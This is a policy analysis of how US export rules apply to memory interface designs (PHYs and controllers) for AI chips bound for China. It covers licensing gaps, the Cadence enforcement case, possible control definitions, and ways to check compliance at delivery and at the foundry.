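The HBM control covers HBM permanently attached to a logic chip that serves as a control interface and includes a PHY, so it would probably cover stacks like NVIDIA's NVHBM, which have the memory controller in the base die. It does not cover the PHY on an AI processor. The design of a base die like NVHBM's could also fall under 3E001, because the HBM control is based on bandwidth, which the interface helps to determine. If the memory controller moves from the processor to the memory stack, exports of its design to China could therefore go from almost unrestricted to requiring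 a licence for every transfer.

### Chips for Chinese factories

The strongest existing restriction, section 744.23 of the EAR (BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*), depends on which factory will make the finished chip. It requires licences for items that are otherwise free to export if the supplier knows they will contribute to certain work in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

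One provision covers design "software" and "technology" for "advanced-node" chips that a factory in one of these countries will produce. For processors, "advanced-node" means roughly the 16- and 14-nanometre generation and anything newer. The provision refers to "Electronic Computer Aided Design (ECAD) or Technology Computer Aided Design (TCAD)". ECAD programs are used to design chips, and TCAD programs simulate transistors and manufacturing. It is unclear whether a finished PHY counts as ECAD technology, because BIS might intend the phrase to cover any technology that goes into a chip's design, or only technology related to the design programs.

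A broader provision covers any item subject to the EAR that the supplier knows will be used to develop or produce chips for a Chinese factory with advanced-node production. Development includes design, so an American PHY for SMIC's 7-nanometre process would need a licence even if it did not count as ECAD technology.

If the supplier does not know how advanced the factory is, it needs a licence for any software or technology in the electronics category, including 3D991 and 3E991. It can supply them without a licence only if it knows that the factory makes nothing but older chips.

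BIS normally refuses licence applications under section 744.23 for companies with headquarters in China. It normally approves them for American companies and those from close allies, unless a Chinese company owns most of the business. If a foreign product outside these licence requirements performs the same function, BIS decides case by case. For example, if Innosilicon already offered a GDDR7 PHY for a SMIC process, Cadence could argue that BIS should let it sell one too, although BIS could still refuse.

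Section 744.23 works better for PHYs than for controllers. A supplier that provides a PHY layout for SMIC's process could hardly deny knowing that the layout was for SMIC. But a customer licensing a controller could truthfully name TSMC as its foundry when it signed the licence, then reuse the code in a later chip made at SMIC. The contract could forbid this reuse, but the supplier might never find out about it.

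### Restricted companies

The Entity List restricts design files, including those classified under 3E991, as much as machines. In July 2025, Cadence pleaded guilty to exporting design software, hardware and "semiconductor design items" without a licence to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the list, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Cadence admitted 61 violations and faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures.

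The Entity List has covered only the companies and subsidiaries it names, and BIS has suspended until November 2026 a rule that would extend it to firms owned by listed companies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that CXMT was not listed, although it leads China's work on HBM. It also describes how Huawei sold its Honor business to a government consortium in 2020 and reportedly transferred some research teams and design capabilities with it. BIS did not list Honor, so Honor could license American technology again.

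Companies that are not on the Entity List can still face restrictions as military end users. The ESD Alliance webinar listed China among the countries where military customers need licences. A supplier of interface designs therefore has to check who the customer is, even when the design is classified under 3E991.

### What a Chinese designer can still license

The table applies these rules to a standard GDDR7 PHY and controller from an American supplier, assuming that they belong in 3E991.

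| Customer and planned chip | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Unlisted Chinese company, chip made by TSMC in Taiwan | Usually no |
| Unlisted Chinese company, chip made at an advanced factory in China | Yes, and BIS normally refuses |
| Unlisted Chinese company, chip made at a Chinese factory of unknown level | Yes, and BIS normally refuses |
| Unlisted Chinese company, chip made at a Chinese factory known to make only older chips | Usually no |
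| Company on the Entity List | Usually yes |
| Chinese military end user | Yes |

The main gap involves unlisted Chinese companies that use foundries outside China. Other rules still limit what these companies can make there. They cannot freely receive finished AI chips above the 3A090 thresholds, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled. But these limits are mostly based on arithmetic performance, and a chip with modest arithmetic performance and fast memory can still run language models well.

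A chip with a processing score of 1,500 falls below 1,600, the lowest threshold in 3A090. It performs about 188 trillion 8-bit operations per second. With the 16 GDDR7 chips of a 512-bit graphics card, it has enough bandwidth to give 32 users of a 16-billion-weight model a total of 2,048 tokens per second. At 32 billion operations per token, this takes about 66 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of what the chip can do. Memory would limit the chip well before arithmetic did, and a control on GDDR7 interface designs would restrict this bottleneck.

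As far as the August text shows, no official measure has closed this gap in 2026. Miller & Chevalier describe a relaxed licensing policy for some advanced chips in January and plans for new rules later in the year, but no new rule on design software in the first half. The August text may confuse readers because it still lists the worldwide licence requirements for the most powerful AI chips from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule and has not been enforcing it.

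### Designs drawn outside the United States

The EAR can also apply to designs from other countries if they contain American parts or were made with American tools. Section 744.23 restricts only items subject to the EAR, so whether it applies to a South Korean or Taiwanese PHY depends on these two tests.

The first test is the de minimis rule, which BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) applies to foreign technology mixed with controlled US technology. For most destinations, including China, the foreign technology comes under the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value. US content counts as controlled only if it would itself need a licence for that destination.

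A new China-wide control on American interface designs would automatically cover some foreign designs that contain them. Suppose a South Korean company charges $2 million for a PHY that includes $600,000 worth of American circuit designs. The American share is 30%, which is above the limit. But if those circuits are in 3E991 and need no licence for China, they don't count, and the controlled share is zero. Under the new control, the same circuits would count and the South Korean PHY would come under the EAR.

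The second test is the foreign direct product rule, a group of rules covering certain items made abroad directly with US software or technology, or in a plant that depends on US equipment. A PHY layout drawn in Seoul with Cadence's software is a direct product of that software. Whether it needs a US licence depends on which rule applies.

The general national security rule in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* has two conditions. The US software or technology must be of a type that BIS controls strictly enough to require written assurances from the recipient, and the foreign product must be subject to national security controls. An ordinary PHY in 3E991 fails the second condition because its only list-based control is for anti-terrorism reasons. The South Korean supplier can therefore usually license it to an unlisted Chinese designer without BIS's approval. It can probably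 do so even for a chip that SMIC will make, though American employees might not be allowed to help, because separate rules limit the support Americans can give certain Chinese factories.

A different rule applies if the customer is Huawei. In 2020, BIS extended its rules to companies anywhere that use US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service. The software that triggers this rule includes ordinary design tools classified under 3D991. A foreign company that uses those tools to design a PHY for a Huawei chip would therefore need a US licence to supply it.

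BIS has enforced the Huawei rule against software as well as physical goods. In June 2026, it fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and automotive software that two German subsidiaries produced for Huawei or its affiliates. Miller & Chevalier explain that the plants relied on American-derived equipment and that Bosch knew who the end users were. The case shows that US law can apply to intangible products made abroad, although it did not involve chip designs.

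Another rule, Section 744.23, already covers complete chip designs. It requires a licence when a Chinese company sends certain AI chip designs abroad for production, if the designs are direct products of US software or technology. Observers cited by the Congressional Research Service saw this as a way to stop Chinese designers from sending advanced designs to foundries in places such as Taiwan. The United States therefore already controls some design files that Chinese engineers create in China with American tools.

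BIS could write a similar rule for interface designs. Almost every supplier in South Korea and Taiwan probably uses Cadence, Synopsys or Siemens software, so it could cover OPENEDGES, InPsytech and GUC. On paper, it could also cover Innosilicon. But CSIS reports that the United States does not expect Chinese companies in China to comply with its broadest direct product rules, and that in practice the rules affect American and allied companies, which face large legal and financial risks. A rule that depended on American design tools would therefore do much more to stop a Taiwanese PHY from reaching China than to stop a Chinese company from supplying one there.

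### Controls in allied countries

A US rule would be easier to enforce if other governments had a matching one. Governments usually coordinate such rules through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers weapons and goods with military uses. Its 42 members include the UK, most EU countries, Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan. The group's control list includes design software for gate-all-around chips, which the United States controls under 3D006. The ESD Alliance describes the arrangement's semiconductor controls as highly targeted, and nothing in its account suggests that they cover memory interface designs. National lists can go further than Wassenaar's, so a drafter would need to check each one before assuming that a foreign PHY could be exported without restriction.

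Adding interface designs to the Wassenaar list would be difficult because members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them. The United States and its allies avoided this problem in September 2024 by agreeing on separate controls on items including gate-all-around process technology and advanced manufacturing equipment. They could do the same for PHYs.

The controls on chipmaking equipment are a possible model for controls on PHYs. In December 2024, the United States extended its direct product rules to more foreign equipment, but exempted exports from countries that had equivalent controls. CSIS reports that Japan and the Netherlands benefited, while South Korea and Taiwan did not have equivalent controls. South Korea and Taiwan both have LPDDR5X PHY suppliers, and a similar exemption for PHYs could give their governments a reason to adopt their own controls. But they might prefer to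 leave enforcement to the United States and avoid Chinese retaliation.

### The cut-off of 2025

In May 2025, the United States briefly came close to a general ban on selling chip design technology to China. BIS sent companies "is informed" letters requiring a licence for specific exports. Such letters usually concern particular customers, but Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* describes these as unusual because they treated the whole of China as a risk.

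Cadence reported that its letter from BIS, dated 23 May, required a licence for EDA software and technology in 3D991 and 3E991 whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere. BIS cited the risk of military use. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025). Siemens confirmed that BIS had also contacted it.

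The letters probably covered interface designs, but the companies' descriptions do not confirm this. If a PHY design is classified under 3E991, a ban on 3E991 technology would naturally include it. However, Cadence refers to "EDA" technology, which could mean only information about the design tools. Synopsys mentioned new export restrictions but did not give the classifications.

The letters applied only to the companies that received them, and the three reported recipients did not include Rambus or the suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea. Chinese customers could keep using software they had already installed, although Kirkland & Ellis note that they could not receive updates, patches or other services. A PHY customer in the same position would keep its layout but lose the supplier's help with testing and faults, so a company near the end of its design would probably suffer less than one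 that had just started.

On 2 July, BIS withdrew the letters. The Congressional Research Service links the withdrawal to China's agreement to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025), Cadence and Synopsys began restoring access, and Siemens said it had restored full access to software and technology classified under 3D991 and 3E991. The restrictions had lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys.

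Synopsys's results for the quarter that ended on 31 July give some idea of the cost to suppliers. Synopsys (2025) reported total revenue of $1.74 billion, up 14% from a year earlier, but said its design IP business had fallen short of expectations. On the earnings call, Synopsys (2025) gave design automation revenue as $1.31 billion, which leaves about $430 million for design IP, down 8%, or roughly $37 million.

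Chief executive Sassine Ghazi gave three reasons why expected IP deals had not gone through. New export restrictions had disrupted the start of chip designs in China, a major foundry customer was in difficulty, and some of Synopsys's own decisions about products and staff had not worked out. Synopsys did not say how much each contributed. The $37 million is also a comparison with the previous year, so it does not measure the sales that the letters prevented.

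The results cannot show whether the letters covered PHYs, either. A Chinese company that lost access to design software might have postponed its chip and so bought no IP, even if the IP was unrestricted. Synopsys's IP segment also includes processor cores, security designs and many interfaces unrelated to memory.

The episode is better evidence of how suppliers and governments would respond to a control on interface designs than of how Chinese chip designers would. BIS could impose the restriction within days by writing to a few companies, which complied. It could lift the restriction just as quickly when the US government wanted something else from China. A formal rule would take longer to change, but the two governments could still bargain over it.

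### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes

The main economic argument against such controls is that they give Chinese suppliers customers they would not otherwise have. A chip designer takes a considerable risk when it chooses a PHY that few others have used, because a fault can force it to remake the whole chip. Many Chinese companies may therefore buy Cadence's designs if they can, because those designs have already worked in manufactured chips. If they can't, they have to use Innosilicon's or design their own, and each chip that works makes the Chinese alternative safer for the next customer. American suppliers also lose revenue that could pay for new designs.

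Reinsch and Junusova take the risk of substitution seriously. They note that the American share of the design and EDA market has been slowly falling and that China accounts for a significant part of sales. Applied Materials, Onto Innovation and the ESD Alliance, which all have an interest in fewer restrictions on sales to China, funded the study. That interest does not explain why Reinsch and Junusova rank substitution below worker shortages and weak enforcement, so the funding gives little reason to doubt the ranking.

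The usual reply is that China would develop substitutes anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service, China adopted a policy in 2014 of building a world-leading chip industry across the whole supply chain by 2030, and it restricts foreign companies' access to its market once Chinese firms can compete. The Service adds that sales before 2018 helped China develop some of its current capabilities. Removing a US restriction also does not guarantee sales. After Washington approved exports of NVIDIA's H20 chip in 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip NVIDIA had designed for China.

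This reply is convincing about the Chinese government's aims, but less so about what individual companies will choose. The government can pay for a domestic PHY, but some chip designers may still be unwilling to rely on it unless a foreign ban leaves them no choice. The objection is therefore strongest for GDDR7 and LPDDR5X, where Innosilicon already offers current designs and mostly needs more customers. It is weaker for HBM, where a Chinese supplier also needs scarce memory samples to test its PHY.

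How long a control lasts also affects the balance. A control that stayed in place might delay an established Chinese designer by about a year, which a government could consider worth the lost sales. The 2025 letters lasted less than six weeks, which was too short to hold back many chips, but they showed Chinese companies that they could lose their American suppliers without warning.

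## How to define the designs to be controlled

The May 2025 letters were quick to write because they applied to everything in two broad export classifications, but they affected far more than AI chips. A lasting control on interface designs would need a narrower definition, and no entry on the US export list provides one. LPDDR5X is the hardest case because a supplier can license the same design for a phone or an AI accelerator. A definition based on the design alone will either cover phones or miss some accelerators. Regulators can distinguish phones from accelerators by defining the control in terms of the finished chip, but the supplier then has to find out what the customer plans to build.

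### Controller, PHY or both

A rule on controllers alone would be easy to get around, because a competent team can write its own controller. PHYs are harder to replace. If the rule covered only PHYs, Rambus could still sell its controllers, but they are of little use to a company without a PHY. Covering both would slow a new team somewhat more than covering PHYs alone and would give the government a second supplier to ask about each planned chip, but it would also mean more licence applications.

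The rule also has to define where the PHY begins. The DFI specification's interface between the controller and the PHY is a convenient boundary, but a company that designs both circuits together can leave that interface out. Defining the PHY by its function would be safer, as the circuits that send and receive signals between a processor and DRAM and adjust the signals' timing and voltage. The definition should also include the link training code and, for custom HBM, the processor's link to the base die.

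### Files and services

A rule limited to hard IP would cover most PHYs but hardly any controllers. Suppliers could also avoid it by sending a PHY's code and analogue circuits separately and having a design house in another country put them together. Synopsys sells a similar service called hardening, which turns interface code into a GDSII layout and positions the power lines and solder bumps. The simplest solution is to cover a design "in any form", including code, layout and finished chips such as MSquare's ML100.

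If the rule covered only files, engineers could still help a restricted company use a PHY it had copied or licensed earlier. Porting, or moving a PHY to another manufacturing process, is the most important service to include because it effectively produces a new PHY. Synopsys also reviews the customer's floor plan, simulates the power supply and signal quality, and helps with the first chips. A drafter could restrict these services whenever the design itself would need a licence.

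A drafter should probably leave out any test model that does not reveal the circuit. Verification IP, for example, is software that checks whether a controller follows the memory standard. It would help a company write its own controller, but it contains none of the PHY's circuits, and ordinary chip companies use it too. Cadence's GDDR7 package includes IBIS models, which describe the electrical behaviour of a chip's pins so that engineers can design a circuit board for the chip. If the rule covered these models, a server company might need a licence to design a board for a processor it had bought legally.

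### The same block in three chips

Each LPDDR5X PHY in the example from Ferro and Kamath has 32 data pins and carries 38.4 gigabytes per second, so a chip's total bandwidth depends on how many copies the designer uses. The table shows three illustrative chips that use this PHY.

| Chip | Copies of the block | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 2 | 77 GB/s |
| Car computer | 8 | 307 GB/s |
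| AI accelerator | 32 | 1,229 GB/s |

These totals fit Ferro and Kamath's ranges of 50 to 100 gigabytes per second for AI on end users' devices, 300 to 500 for local equipment such as base stations, and more than 1,000 for the cloud. The accelerator would have 1,024 data pins, as many as one HBM3E stack, but would need a much larger board.

The supplier can deliver identical files to all three customers, and the files do not show how many copies each customer will use. Exempting particular industries would not solve this. Synopsys offers automotive-grade LPDDR5X interfaces, for example, but a customer could also put one in an accelerator.

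### Four possible parameters

The clearest parameter is the memory standard, because suppliers advertise which standards their designs support. A rule could list GDDR7, LPDDR5X, HBM3E and HBM4. But it would cover many phone chips, and the government would have to update the list whenever JEDEC published a new standard, such as LPDDR6, which suppliers already offer. The list would also miss proprietary connections such as the one in NVHBM, unless the rule added designs with similar performance.

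A more basic problem with limiting the data rate per pin is that the memory with the highest bandwidth has the slowest pins. Standard HBM4 runs at 8 gigabits per second per pin, compared with up to 9.6 for LPDDR5X. Any single limit low enough to cover HBM4 would also cover the LPDDR5X in phones. A drafter could set a separate limit for each memory family, but suppliers would then sell versions just below each limit. If the limit for LPDDR5X were 9 gigabits per second, the accelerator's designer could license a PHY that runs at 8.533 gigabits per second and use 36 copies instead of 32, for the same total of 1,229 gigabytes per second.

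The process node can be used to define which PHY layouts are controlled, but not which controller code, because the code isn't tied to a process until the customer chooses one. A designer can also put the PHY on a small separate chip made on an older process and connect it to an advanced AI processor in the same package. Innosilicon's LPDDR5X interfaces for 28- and 22-nanometre processes might suit such a chip. The process node is therefore more useful for exempting old designs than for identifying AI chips.

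Total bandwidth of the finished chip comes closest to measuring what the control is meant to limit. The phone chip has 77 gigabytes per second and the car computer 307, while an accelerator with four HBM4 stacks has 8,192. But a gaming card with 16 GDDR7 chips has 2,048, which is more than the LPDDR5X accelerator's 1,229. Any bandwidth threshold that covers that accelerator would also cover the gaming card, so the rule would need a second criterion, such as use in a data center. The supplier also has to rely on the customer's description of the chip, and the customer can change the plan after receiving the files.

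### The 6,500 GB/s threshold

The United States already uses total bandwidth in a licensing rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had normally refused applications to export AI chips to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) lets it consider each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if the exporter meets several other conditions. The rule gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below both limits. An independent American laboratory must confirm the figures before each shipment, and may do so by testing a sample.

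BIS's easier review policy for advanced AI chips applies only to models that were already on sale in the United States. As Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, this excludes chips designed specially for export, so a company cannot get the easier review by designing a new chip just under the limits. A control on interface designs could not use this safeguard, because the chips that would use those designs do not exist yet.

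The bandwidth limit affects only how BIS reviews an application. Whether the exporter needs a licence at all still depends mainly on arithmetic performance.

A drafter could still reuse the definition of total DRAM bandwidth, which is hard to get around. It adds up all the bandwidth between the processor and its DRAM, such as HBM or GDDR, wherever the memory is and however the processor reaches it. It excludes only memory reached over connections that BIS already counts as "interconnect bandwidth". Connections to other chips in the same package do not count as interconnect, so a designer could not lower the total by moving the PHYs to a separate chip in that package.

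But 6,500 is much too high for a control on GDDR7 and LPDDR5X designs, because reaching it would take so many memory chips.

| Memory | Bandwidth of each chip or stack | Number needed for 6,500 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 2,048 GB/s | 4 |
| GDDR7 at 32 Gbps per pin | 128 GB/s | 51 |
| LPDDR5X at 9.6 Gbps, 32 pins | 38.4 GB/s | 170 |

The LPDDR5X version would need 5,440 data pins. Fitting either 51 GDDR7 chips or 170 LPDDR5X chips around one processor would be very difficult, so accelerators that use these memories would normally stay far below the limit. A limit of about 1,000 gigabytes per second would be more useful.

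A limit on each PHY block would not keep a whole system below 6,500 gigabytes per second either. Suppose a rule covered any block that carries more than 100 gigabytes per second. It would cover a GDDR7 block running at 32 gigabits per second per pin, but not one running at 24 gigabits, which carries only 96 gigabytes per second. A designer could divide 68 of these slower, uncontrolled blocks among four processors, each with 17 memory chips, for a total of 6,528 gigabytes per second. If the processors were in separate packages, the January rule would normally count the memory of each one separately, at 1,632 gigabytes per second. The four processors would be less efficient than one processor with four HBM4 stacks because they would have to exchange data.

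The supplier might not have to reduce the speed. GDDR7 has four independent channels, so the supplier could divide a 32-pin PHY into two 16-pin blocks that each carry 64 gigabytes per second. A limit on the data rate per pin would prevent this, because dividing a block does not make its pins slower.

### How processor cores are controlled

Export law already controls one kind of circuit design by its technical parameters. Entry 3E002 in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* covers technology for developing or producing a processor core with an arithmetic unit at least 32 bits wide, if the core also has any of these features:

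- It has a vector unit designed to perform more than two calculations at once on floating-point vectors, which are lists of numbers in a format that can represent fractions.
- It can produce more than four floating-point results of 64 bits or more per clock cycle.
- It can produce more than eight results per cycle from multiplying 16-bit fixed-point numbers and adding them to a running total.

A supplier can check all of this in the core's specification without asking about the customer's plans. The entry uses the manufacturing process only to exempt old cores, made at 130 nanometres or above with no more than five metal layers. It doesn't limit the number of cores in a chip, so a customer can combine many uncontrolled ones. An equivalent entry for PHYs would likewise let a customer combine many uncontrolled LPDDR5X PHYs.

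The best-known example of such a control in practice involves Arm. In December 2022, Arm concluded that the United States and Britain would not approve licences to sell its Neoverse V designs to the Chinese company Alibaba because their performance was too high, according to the news site Rappler, citing the Financial Times. This was Arm's own judgement, and no formal refusal was reported. The designs were the Neoverse V1 and V2 cores, and Tom's Hardware's *China's Access to Arm's Advanced Chip Designs Limited by U.S. Export Controls* also attributes the restriction to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The US export control entry that applied was probably 3E002, because it covers fast cores and requires a licence for China.

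Arm confirmed the restriction in 2023, when it applied to list its shares in the United States. *Chip Company Arm Discloses China-Related Export Licensing Challenges* (Export Compliance Daily, 2023) reported that Arm thought it unlikely that either government would license its fastest Neoverse processor for China. Arm had met some Chinese demand with cores below the limits, and had released a modified version of its interconnect IP, the circuits that link parts of a chip, to stay below BIS's performance thresholds for China.

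PHY suppliers would probably do the same, offering versions just slow enough to avoid the control. But Arm also began requiring licensees to disclose which factories would make their chips, yet China still accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the 2023 financial year. This suggests a supplier can ask customers about their finished chips without losing most of their business.

Flaherty's *Farewell Cortex as ARM looks to product rebranding and China risks* reports that Britain aligned its controls on high-performance cores with American ones in 2025. By then, car companies were starting to use the newer Neoverse V3 core for autonomous driving. A control on fast cores for data centers could therefore affect cars too, much as a control on LPDDR5X would.

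Arm has since begun selling its own data-center processor, the AGI CPU, with 136 Neoverse V3 cores, according to Dolphin Research. Traders Union's *Arm says AI CPU export curbs to China would be hard* reports that its customers include ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, argued that controls on AI-capable CPUs would be difficult to enforce because the chips have so many uses. Haas has a commercial interest in that argument, and ByteDance might use the processors outside China. Even so, a company that cannot license a design may be able to buy a product that contains it. For example, a company that could not license a GDDR7 PHY might still buy gaming cards, unless another rule restricted them.

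### Published standards and open-source designs

The exemption that keeps JEDEC's standards outside US export rules also applies to published research papers and open-source designs. A treaty could in theory restrict this material, but it could not take back existing copies.

Open-source designs matter mainly for controls on controllers. LiteDRAM, for example, is a memory controller that anyone can download and change. It supports older memories such as DDR3 and DDR4, and engineers mostly use it with programmable chips, so adapting it to GDDR7 or LPDDR5X would take a lot of work, though a new team would not have to start from nothing. An export rule could cover the team's unpublished changes if the team sent them abroad, but not if it used them only in its own chips at home. And if a Chinese supplier published a good GDDR7 controller, a control on GDDR7 controllers would lose most of its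 value.

Another reason to concentrate on PHYs is that their designs are much less likely to become public. A layout for an advanced process contains confidential information about the foundry's technology, so the supplier usually cannot publish it without the foundry's permission. Publishing it would also give away the supplier's main product. Papers such as the one on the Kaiserslautern PHY explain how the circuits fit together, but a reader would still have to draw and test them.

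The definition would also need an exception for work on future standards. Otherwise, American engineers might need a licence to discuss the next version of GDDR with Chinese members of JEDEC.

### Three sample definitions

The samples below show several ways to combine these choices. Each would also cover training code and porting, but exclude published material and test models that do not reveal the circuit.

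- **By standard:** any controller or PHY design, in any form, that supports GDDR7, LPDDR5X, HBM3E or a later version of these memories.
- **By PHY performance:** any PHY design, in any form, that can carry more than 20 gigabits per second on each data pin, or that connects to a memory stack with at least 500 data pins.
- **By finished chip:** any controller or PHY design, in any form, that the supplier knows or should know is for a data-center chip with more than 1,000 gigabytes per second of total DRAM bandwidth.

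The table applies them to the four types of chip, with two versions of the accelerator.

| Chip | By standard | By PHY performance | By finished chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 2 LPDDR5X blocks, 77 GB/s | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Gaming card, 16 GDDR7 chips, 2,048 GB/s | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Car computer, 8 LPDDR5X blocks, 307 GB/s | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
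| Accelerator, 4 HBM4 stacks, 8,192 GB/s | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Accelerator, 32 LPDDR5X blocks, 1,229 GB/s | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

A definition based on the memory standard is the easiest to apply, but it would require licences for many phone and car chips. BIS could exempt those chips, but suppliers would then have to find out what the customer was building, which this definition was supposed to avoid.

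If controlled designs were defined by PHY performance, suppliers could check their own data sheets to see whether a design was covered. The definition would cover gaming cards, but few companies design those, so BIS could review each license application. Its main weakness is that it would miss the LPDDR5X accelerator. Suppliers could also avoid the control by offering a GDDR7 PHY limited to 20 gigabits per second per pin. Sixteen memory chips at that speed would still provide 1,280 gigabytes per second, slightly more than the LPDDR5X accelerator has.

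The definition by finished chip separates all five examples correctly if customers tell the truth. A customer could describe a chip with 12 LPDDR5X blocks and 461 gigabytes per second, then build one with 32 blocks. A card maker could license a GDDR7 PHY for a gaming processor and later sell that processor to data centers. An honest designer could keep each processor at 900 gigabytes per second and use more of them. Lowering the limit to 500 would make this more expensive, but it would leave car computers less room to improve if data centers also began to use their chips.

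Some suppliers could apply this definition more easily than others. A PHY supplier that reviews the floor plan can usually see how many copies the customer intends to use. A controller supplier may see only the settings for one memory interface, so it would have to ask the customer.

The most practical control would probably define GDDR7 and HBM designs by the performance of the PHY, and LPDDR5X designs by the finished chip they are used in. Cadence would then need a licence to supply any fast GDDR7 or HBM PHY to a restricted country. It could still supply LPDDR5X designs to a phone company there after getting a signed description of the planned chip. A treaty could use the same technical limits, but would have to apply them to each chip at tape-out to also cover interfaces that companies design for themselves.

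## How to check compliance and detect evasion

A customer can copy a design file without loss and keep using it after the licence ends, so inspectors cannot track it as they would a shipment of memory chips. They have to look for signs of its use when the supplier delivers the files or answers questions about them, when the foundry makes the chip, and in the finished chip, which preserves the circuit's layout.

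### Licence and delivery records

A PHY licence normally names the customer, the memory type and the manufacturing process, and often limits how many chip designs may use the PHY. Suppliers usually deliver the files through a download portal, which can record the account, file, time and network address for each download. Customers who pay royalties also report how many chips they have sold. A regulator with access to these records would know who received each design and what they said it was for. This check takes the least effort because only the supplier has to cooperate.

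The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has long counted making software available for download abroad as an export. BIS has generally not counted letting foreigners use software on an American server if they cannot download it.

The records stop at delivery, so they cannot show that a customer later copied the files. They can also name the wrong customer, because a supplier may not know who owns the company it is dealing with. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) again postpones the rule that would extend the Entity List to listed companies' subsidiaries, this time until 10 January 2027.

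### The Cadence case

Even good records are of little use unless someone outside the company reads them. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls by supplying China's National University of Defense Technology. The United States had added the university to the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers that US officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

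*Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* (US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes how the sales went through Central South CAD Center (CSCC), an alias for the university, and later through Phytium, a chip company closely associated with it. Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary exported design tools at least 59 times by September 2020. The subsidiary's employees installed design hardware on the university's campus in Changsha, and university staff downloaded software and IP from Cadence's portals. The Justice Department does not name the IP blocks, so it is unclear whether they included memory interfaces.

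On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer warned colleagues that sales to the university would need licences. Three months later, the head of sales in China told staff to call the customer CSCC in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters. Some contracts with CSCC gave the university as the place of work. Employees in China, some of whom earned commission on the sales, hid the real customer from Cadence's compliance staff.

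Cadence dropped CSCC in September 2020 because of its link to the university, but then let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium. Cadence supplied Phytium with software and IP until February 2021, and stopped dealing with the company in March after an internal review. It did not report the violations voluntarily. BIS and the FBI investigated, but neither the press release nor the Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), explains what first led them to the sales. The criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million and the civil penalties to more than $95 million. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, leaving a total of about $140.6 million.

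The penalty came ten years after the listing, long enough for a chip designer to complete several generations of products. An outside auditor might have found the university much sooner by comparing the customer's stated identity with the sites where Cadence installed hardware. A control on interface designs would need such audits, because the supplier's own staff may have reasons not to check who the customer is.

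### Support requests

A supplier's engineers may learn from a customer's questions after delivery which foundry it is using, how many copies of the PHY are on the chip and how close the chip is to tape-out. If a customer licensed an LPDDR5X PHY for a car computer with eight copies, then asked how to supply power to 32, the supplier would know that the plan had changed. The engineers would have to report this, which could lose the supplier the customer, so a government would probably need to make reporting compulsory.

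Monitoring support requests catches careless licensees better than determined ones. A company with an illicit copy will not contact the supplier. It may instead hire engineers who have used the PHY before or get advice from another licensee. A customer that downloads a PHY and never asks a question may have passed it on or cancelled the project, so a long silence justifies little more than asking the customer for a progress report.

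### The foundry at tape-out

The foundry receives the layout of the whole chip, and sometimes it also inserts the PHY. A chip designer can place a PHY without seeing inside it. The supplier can provide timing models and an outline that shows the block's size, the positions of its connections and the areas where other wires cannot go. The designer puts this outline in the chip's layout and connects wires to it. The supplier sends the full PHY layout directly to the foundry, which replaces the outline with it at tape-out.

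In IP merging, a foundry inserts a block's full layout into the customer's chip design. Foundries commonly offer this for their own component libraries and for some outside suppliers' blocks. In other cases, the customer receives the full layout and merges it itself. A government could make foundry merging a condition of every PHY licence. The customer would then never hold a layout it could copy, and the foundry could refuse to merge one without the supplier's approval for that particular chip. This would be a much stronger control than a contract, but it would not protect layouts that customers already have, and it would depend on the foundry's staff keeping the files safe.

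Hard IP often carries a tag, which is text in the layout file on a layer that the foundry does not print. The tag identifies the supplier, product and version. Foundries can use tags to list the IP in each chip, which helps suppliers collect royalties. But anyone who can edit the layout can delete the tag, so tags mainly help keep track of honest customers.

Comparing the shapes in the layout is a better way to find a copied PHY. Foundries already use software that searches layouts for patterns that are hard to manufacture, and similar software could search for a known PHY. A thief using the same manufacturing process would want to change as little as possible, because small changes to an analogue circuit can stop it working. The supplier can also hide a watermark in the layout by choosing among arrangements that work equally well. If each customer's copy has a different watermark, the foundry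 can tell whose copy leaked.

The supplier has to give the foundry a reference layout for these tests, and the foundry has to be willing to run them. The tests will usually miss a PHY that engineers have redrawn for another process. They are also poor at finding a copied controller, because it looks much like the rest of the chip's logic. Contracts may also forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design files, as BIS noted when it wrote its January 2025 rule for foundries.

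### Inspecting finished chips

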